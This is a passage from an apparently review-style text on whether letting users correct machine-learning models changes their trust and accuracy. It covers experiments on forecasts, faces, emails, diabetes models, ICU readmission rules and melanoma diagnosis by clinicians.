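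The model did not use any feedback during either experiment. The researchers had told participants that it would use their feedback after they had reviewed all 20 emails. When asked about an email that the weak model got wrong, 82% of the people who gave feedback and 53% of those who gave none expected it to get the email right next time. Many people thought that a model simply learns from experience, and one wrote that "the machine gains consciousness".

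Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback to the weak model. Its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with the corrected answers and 86.2% with the suggested words. The people who gave feedback were therefore right to think it could improve the model, while those who gave none had no reason to expect improvement.

### Why the results conflict

"Trust" does not mean the same thing in all these experiments, and people had different kinds of control.

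| Experiment | What people could change | Effect they could see | Use or willingness to use | Stated trust | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Single forecasts | Immediate | Rose | Not measured directly | Rose relative to their own |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Boxes around faces | Later images improved for some, by design | Not measured | Fell | Fell |
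| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | Boxes around faces | None on later images | Not measured | No significant change | No significant change |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, texts | Answers and lists of words | None on later passages | Not measured | No significant change | No significant change |
| Lee and colleagues | Topics of recommended papers | New recommendations | No significant change | Rose | Not measured |
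| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Answers or important words | None, but promised | Rose with suggested words | Rose | Fell with suggested words |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Answers or important words | None, but promised | No clear effect of feedback | Fell with suggested words and no explanation | No significant change |

With the weak email model, suggesting words raised trust but lowered perceived accuracy among the same people, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. The accuracy question was about what the model could do now, while the trust question asked whether people would trust it to sort their boss's emails, presumably after it had learned from their suggestions. Honeycutt and colleagues' trust statements were about how the system was already performing. Someone who has just corrected 18 errors could reasonably be unimpressed by the system's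 work so far but expect it to improve.

People can also use a model more without trusting it more. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts had to accept all of them or none. Those who could adjust them could use the model and still change a forecast that looked wrong, which makes using it a better option even for someone with no more trust in it.

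The tasks differed in how easily people could see errors. Anyone can see that a box surrounds a tree instead of a face. Someone adjusting a forecast has no answer to check it against and learns only later how far off the forecasts were on average, so she can make changes without seeing proof that the model performs badly. Someone choosing research papers is judging them by her own interests, so a poor recommendation may seem like a misunderstanding she can correct.

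The studies also required different amounts of work from participants. Dietvorst and colleagues let people leave a forecast alone, and Lee and colleagues let them rate as many or as few papers and terms as they liked. Honeycutt and colleagues required people to fix every error they found, and acknowledge that optional feedback might have different effects. But compulsory work cannot be the whole explanation, because feedback was also compulsory for the weak email model, where it raised trust.

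Seeing a system improve seems to have a limited effect on trust. In the 2020 face experiment, people who saw the system improve after their corrections still trusted it less than people who saw the same improvement without correcting anything. People might have placed more trust in a system that clearly learned from a specific correction, but none of these experiments compared a system that actually used people's feedback with an otherwise identical one that ignored it.

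### Is lower trust a failure or a correction?

Whether lower trust is a failure or a correction depends on how much trust the system deserves. Researchers can't tell which it is from trust ratings alone, because there is no right answer to how strongly someone should agree that a system "performs reliably". Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy are more useful, since researchers can compare them with its actual accuracy.

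The 2020 face experiment comes closest to an answer. People who corrected boxes had no better evidence about the system's accuracy than those who did not. Both groups saw 18 errors and judged every image, and the researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of either the right or the wrong results. Something other than evidence must therefore have lowered the correctors' estimates, probably how well they remembered the errors or how annoying they found them. This suggests the lower estimates reflect a bias rather than a better understanding of the system's accuracy.

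The result doesn't quite settle whether the lower trust was a mistake. The statistical tests compare the two groups with each other, not with the system's real accuracy, and a biased estimate can still be closer to the truth if the other group's is too high. In 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues described the earlier result as an underestimate, which would make the lower trust a mistake. Such a mistake could do harm in practice. They cite a case in which train operators who distrusted automatic alarms switched them off, and accidents increased.

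Higher trust needs the same scrutiny, because in two experiments a sense of control seems to have improved people's opinion of a system by more than its output justified. Lee and colleagues' participants trusted the LIMEADE version more although it did not give them better papers. Honeycutt and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people who could adjust a citation recommender's settings found the same recommendations more relevant.

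Using the model more was sensible in this task. In the last round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who relied on their own judgment missed the students' real results by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. People had chosen their own methods, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large.

That doesn't make slight control a good safeguard. None of the studies tested whether people who could adjust a model by two percentiles would accept it even if it performed worse than they did. If they would, a company could win over reluctant users with a control that has almost no effect. For example, a doctor might use a melanoma classifier more readily if a slider let her change its risk estimate by two percentage points. But she could do very little when the classifier treated a ruler as a sign of cancer.

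Bogani and colleagues tested whether being able to change a system, in this case through concept corrections, makes people rely on it more appropriately, and found no significant benefit. The experiments on forecasts, faces, textbooks, papers and emails did not test this question.

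## Studies with doctors and other domain experts

The experiments on trust mostly used tasks that need no specialist training, such as spotting faces or sorting emails. People who know a subject well should be able to tell a model more and notice more of its mistakes. Several studies have involved nurses, doctors and other specialists, but only the 12 clinicians in the experiment by Furby and colleagues could correct a model's concepts.

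### Nurses who edited the training data

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts diabetes. They were nurses, paramedics, assistants and trainees, all with experience of diabetes care, though 63 were under 30. The model was trained on the records of 768 women, with eight facts about each, such as blood glucose and age. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the accuracy shown on the screen by changing the training data.

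They could do this by hand, either leaving out one of the eight facts or limiting its values, for example to exclude patients over 80. They could also select problems the system had found in the data, such as extreme values, and let an algorithm fix them. After each change, the program retrained the model.

The researchers chose these records because they had faults, including a suspicious number of zeros. In separate interviews, one participant suggested that the zeros might come from a system fault rather than from the patients. When an algorithm flags a blood pressure of zero as unusual, a nurse can tell that it must be wrong.

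Participants saw information about the training data (such as averages and a quality score), information about the model (its main rules and risk factors), or both. An attempt succeeded if it raised accuracy above the starting level.

| Information shown | People | Improved the model | Successful attempts by hand | Successful automatic fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25 | 59% | 64% | 43% |
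| Model | 27 | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 18 | 89% | 75% | 59% |

People who saw both kinds of information ended with significantly more accurate models than the others. The other two groups did not differ significantly, but the paper misreports their results. It gives 59% for a group of 25 people and 40% for a group of 27, and no whole number of people produces either figure. Since 16 out of 27 is 59% and 10 out of 25 is 40%, the paper must have swapped either the percentages or the group sizes.

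The group shown both kinds of information may also have had an advantage because the members who finished were unusually persistent. The researchers excluded 22 of the 92 people they recruited because they had not finished the tasks or questions. If the groups started out about the same size, this group lost the most people.

A bigger problem is that the accuracy on the screen came from the test patients, so participants tried out their changes on the same patients that the researchers used to judge the result. If a fifth of the 768 patients were in the test set, one more correct prediction would have raised accuracy by about 0.65 percentage points and counted as an improvement. Participants could make several attempts and keep the best. When Wu and colleagues let people edit a classifier of film reviews in this way, the visible score rose but results on new reviews did not.

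Trust, measured once at the end, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did understanding. People who saw both kinds of information found the task more demanding. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that the extra effort did not harm trust, but the groups may have been too small for a modest effect to show.

They interviewed another 30 healthcare workers, and 16 of them found information about the model alone insufficient or hard to act on. Participants already had views on which risk factors mattered. One said that some specialists might consider insulin important but nurses did not. Six of the ten people who saw only information about the model worried that wrong changes would lead to poor predictions. Some wanted to make changes as a group, or to have a panel of nurses and doctors approve them.

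### Better scores without more trust

In that experiment, people chose when to edit by hand and when to use automatic fixes, so the higher success rate of editing by hand did not come from a fair comparison. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) randomly assigned people to one method or the other in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics online, some still in training, and put 37 in each group. Everyone had ten minutes to improve a diabetes model and saw information about both the model and the data.

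Of those who edited by hand, 84% beat the starting accuracy, compared with 67% of those who used automatic fixes. The manual editors' final models were also significantly more accurate. Manual editors clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often.

The researchers measured trust by questionnaire before and after the task. Trust rose slightly in both groups, but neither the rise nor the difference between the groups was significant. People with more accurate models did not trust them significantly more either. If trust had come to match performance, one would expect the two to be linked, but the final models may have differed too little in accuracy to show it.

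Scores on a test about how the system worked rose significantly among people who edited by hand but not among those who used automatic fixes. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that people learn more from manual control.

In written comments, people in both groups valued being able to change the data. Several who edited by hand were uneasy about how much they could change, and one wrote that "there is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly". Others became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining manual and automatic methods, having users' colleagues approve changes, and making every change easy to undo.

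This unease seems reasonable, because an edit can raise the score without being medically sound. For example, a nurse who excludes patients over 80 from the training data may raise average accuracy but leave the model unable to learn about those patients.

Neither experiment can show that medical knowledge produced the improvements, because neither had a comparison group without that knowledge. A layperson who tried different settings and watched the score, or a program making random changes, might have done as well. The experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues is better evidence that human judgment helped, because it compared people's edits with random ones.

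### Two rejected rules in intensive care

Yang (2024), in *Information-theoretic partition-based models for interpretable machine learning*, describes a pilot at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands with a model that estimates the risk that a patient who leaves intensive care will return within seven days. The model was trained on data from 9,737 patients and consists of five rules, plus an estimate for patients whom no rule covers.

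One expert from the hospital read the rules and objected to two of them. With the rule overlays described earlier, a user can rewrite a rule, but here the expert could only reject a rule and name the variable that made it irrelevant. The program then deleted the rule and searched for a replacement without that variable. It scored each candidate rule $S'$ by

$$
r(S') = \frac{L(M') - L(M' \cup \{S'\})}{\text{number of newly covered patients}}
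$$

Here $M'$ is the set of remaining rules, and $L$ is a score that is lower for simple rules that fit the data well. A rule that lowers $L$ by 50 and covers 100 new patients scores 0.5, so it ranks above one that lowers $L$ by 60 but covers 300 new patients, which scores 0.2.

| | Rejected rule | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First objection | At least two platelet tests on the first day, low urea at the end, and a stay in a particular unit: 1.9% risk | At least two white-cell tests on the first day, with the other conditions unchanged: 1.9% risk |
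| Second objection | High average white-cell count on the last day: 16.2% risk | No result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, on the last day: 3.0% risk |

Yang tested the two changes separately. The chance that the model ranked a random readmitted patient above a random one who was not readmitted was 70.5% originally, 70.6% with the first change and 70.4% with the second. Changing the model to follow the expert's instructions therefore had almost no effect on its accuracy.

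It is less clear whether this did what the expert wanted. The expert rejected a condition about how many platelet tests a patient had, and the program replaced it with one about how many white-cell tests. Yang calls the similarity a coincidence, but doctors often order the two tests together, so one count can probably stand in for the other. If the expert objected because the number of tests reflects the staff's habits more than the patient's health, the same objection applies to the replacement.

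The second change replaced a rule about high-risk patients with one about low-risk patients. The original model gave patients not covered by any rule a risk of 5.9%, so the estimated risk for someone with a very high white-cell count could drop from 16% to about 6%. The overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether that is an improvement. The expert did not review the replacements.

The pilot included no measure of physicians' trust, although Yang writes in the abstract that removing clinically irrelevant conditions enhances it. Yang accepts in the discussion that only user studies could show whether trust had increased.

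### Diagnoses explained in dermatologists' terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) listed signs that dermatologists use, such as "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules" at the edge of a mole. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 photographs with these signs, and a concept bottleneck model learned to detect them. The model predicted melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma signs.

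The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to diagnose photographs, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the signs the model had found also marked on the photographs. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that people identified correctly.

| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the model | Agreement when the model was wrong |
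|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

Seeing the model's diagnosis made clinicians significantly more accurate, but adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further. The explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the model's decisions by about 18%. They also agreed with the model significantly more often, including when it was wrong, though the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance.

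Explanations therefore increased trust much more clearly than they improved decisions. With explanations, clinicians could see how certain the model was, but their average trust score was almost the same when it was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96).

The clinicians' own explanations also raise a problem for concept corrections. When diagnosing alone, they had selected the signs that supported their diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues measured how far two lists, $A$ and $B$, overlapped:

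$$
\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{number of signs in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{number in } A + \text{number in } B}
$$

If two clinicians each name two signs and share one, their overlap is 0.5. The average overlap between two clinicians looking at the same photograph was only 0.28, about the same as between a clinician and the model (0.27). So if these clinicians had been able to correct the model's signs, they would often have corrected the same photograph differently, and simulated corrections leave out this disagreement.

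Corrections could also have had large effects. When the model had found exactly two signs of melanoma, removing either would have reversed its diagnosis. But the clinicians could only read the explanations, so the study provides no evidence about whether they would have corrected the right signs.

The same group repeated the comparison in Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 photographs while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

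Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The new model was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence along the way. The study made these changes all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

In both studies, the explanations came last, so practice or greater care could have contributed to the improvement. Half the photographs in the second study showed melanomas, whereas most moles doctors see in clinics are harmless. The second study did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether trust became better justified as accuracy rose.

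### Experts' knowledge in the inputs

Experts can also help before training by deciding how to describe the data. Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two case studies in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*.

The first case study used data from 52 Spanish provinces to predict the severity of Covid-19 outbreaks. The researchers sorted each week into one of four levels of infection and one of four levels of travel, rather than giving the model raw daily counts. The model received both levels for the six weeks before an outbreak. They chose six weeks because a change in travel takes about three weeks to affect reported cases, and another three weeks would show the trend.

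In the second case study, researchers classified the movements of 71 fishing vessels off north-west France, for example as trawling or anchored. They divided each voyage into three-hour episodes and calculated features such as speed, distance from port and how much the path curved. A model using these features was 98% accurate.

That figure may overstate how well the model works. Each episode began an hour after the previous one, so neighbouring episodes shared two hours of the same voyage. Unless the researchers kept overlapping episodes together when they split the data, the model was partly tested on movements that were also in its training data. The features also helped to produce the labels, because the researchers used them to sort episodes into clusters and experts then labelled typical episodes from the clusters. This makes it less surprising that a model can recover the labels from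 the same features.

Cappuccio and colleagues also used knowledge of the subject to improve explanations. Their explanation tool invents cases similar to a real one, checks what the model predicts for them, and summarises the pattern as rules. Invented at random, a vessel might have a minimum speed of 10 knots and a median speed of 4, which is impossible. They therefore required every invented vessel to satisfy

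$$
\text{minimum speed} \le \text{lower quartile} \le \text{median} \le \text{upper quartile}
$$

For Covid-19, they made it unlikely that infection would jump suddenly from the lowest level to the highest. But some of this "human knowledge" came from the data, since the program estimated from past records how often one level followed another. For the vessels, it used decision trees to choose which features to vary, because the relationships were too complex for an expert to state precisely.

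The case studies show that a team can build experts' knowledge into standard tools without changing the learning algorithm. The studies had no comparison group, so they can't show how much that knowledge improved the models or whether other experts would have made similar choices.

### What each design can establish

| Study | Participants | What they could change | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
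| Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024 | 70 healthcare workers, plus 30 interviewed | Training data | Accuracy, understanding, trust |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025 | 74 healthcare workers | Training data | Accuracy, understanding, change in trust |
| Yang | 1 hospital expert | Variables in two rules | Accuracy |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Nothing | Diagnoses, confidence, trust |
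| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Nothing | Diagnoses, eye movements |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | Researchers and experts | Features and limits on invented cases | Accuracy, realism of invented cases |

A pilot with one expert can show that a procedure works from start to finish and reveal ways it can go wrong. The near-identical replacement rule in Leiden shows that banning a variable does not always remove the reasoning behind it. Two objections from one doctor are not enough to establish how often this happens or whether another doctor would have made the same objections.

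A case study describes the work in more detail, such as why a six-week window suits an epidemic. But a method's developers usually know it best and can keep adjusting their choices until the results look good, so others may find it harder to use.

Controlled experiments can estimate only the effect of what differs between the groups. The 2025 experiment on diabetes models compared two ways of editing data, so it provides little evidence about whether experts should edit data at all. The dermatology studies compared diagnoses with and without explanations, so they provide no evidence about the effect of giving users control over the model.

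Testing the argument for oversight requires a different comparison. Researchers could randomly assign dermatologists to see a model's concepts with or without the ability to correct them, using photographs with biopsy results and a realistic number of model errors. Bogani and colleagues ran an experiment much like this, but with members of the public judging emails and sparrows.

### The cost of experts' time

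For the 2024 model, fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 photographs, which is a lot of work. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary network (81% against 80%) and could also output the signs it had detected. The later model reduced the annotation work by also learning the diagnosis from photographs without annotations.

Reading an explanation takes far less time. In the part of the 2025 dermatology study that used the dedicated device, dermatologists who agreed with the model looked at about 23 points on the screen with explanations and 19 without. At about 0.3 seconds per point, the difference is roughly one second per photograph. Dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the model, with or without explanations.

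The form of the model also affects how much experts have to check. The Leiden expert had five rules to check. Another standard method produced 851 rules from the same data, more than most doctors would have time to read, and predicted readmission less well. Having a panel approve each change, as some nurses suggested, would reduce the risk of mistakes but multiply the hours experts spend.

Experts may also need technical help. Cappuccio and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn knowledge about epidemics into a program that generates realistic cases. This worked after several rounds of instructions, but someone still had to test and debug the code, which many domain experts can't do.

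None of these studies followed experts using such controls in their daily work, so they did not measure how often doctors correct a model once the novelty has worn off, how much time these corrections take away from patients, or whether misdiagnoses fall.

There is little evidence from clinics even for ordinary diagnostic AI. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a 2026 review, covers 11 prospective studies. Nine reported how well dermatologists diagnosed melanoma and five how well AI did, but only one reported how well dermatologists did with AI's help. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024), conducted at several German centres, compared AI with dermatologists but did not examine whether the AI changed their decisions about patients.
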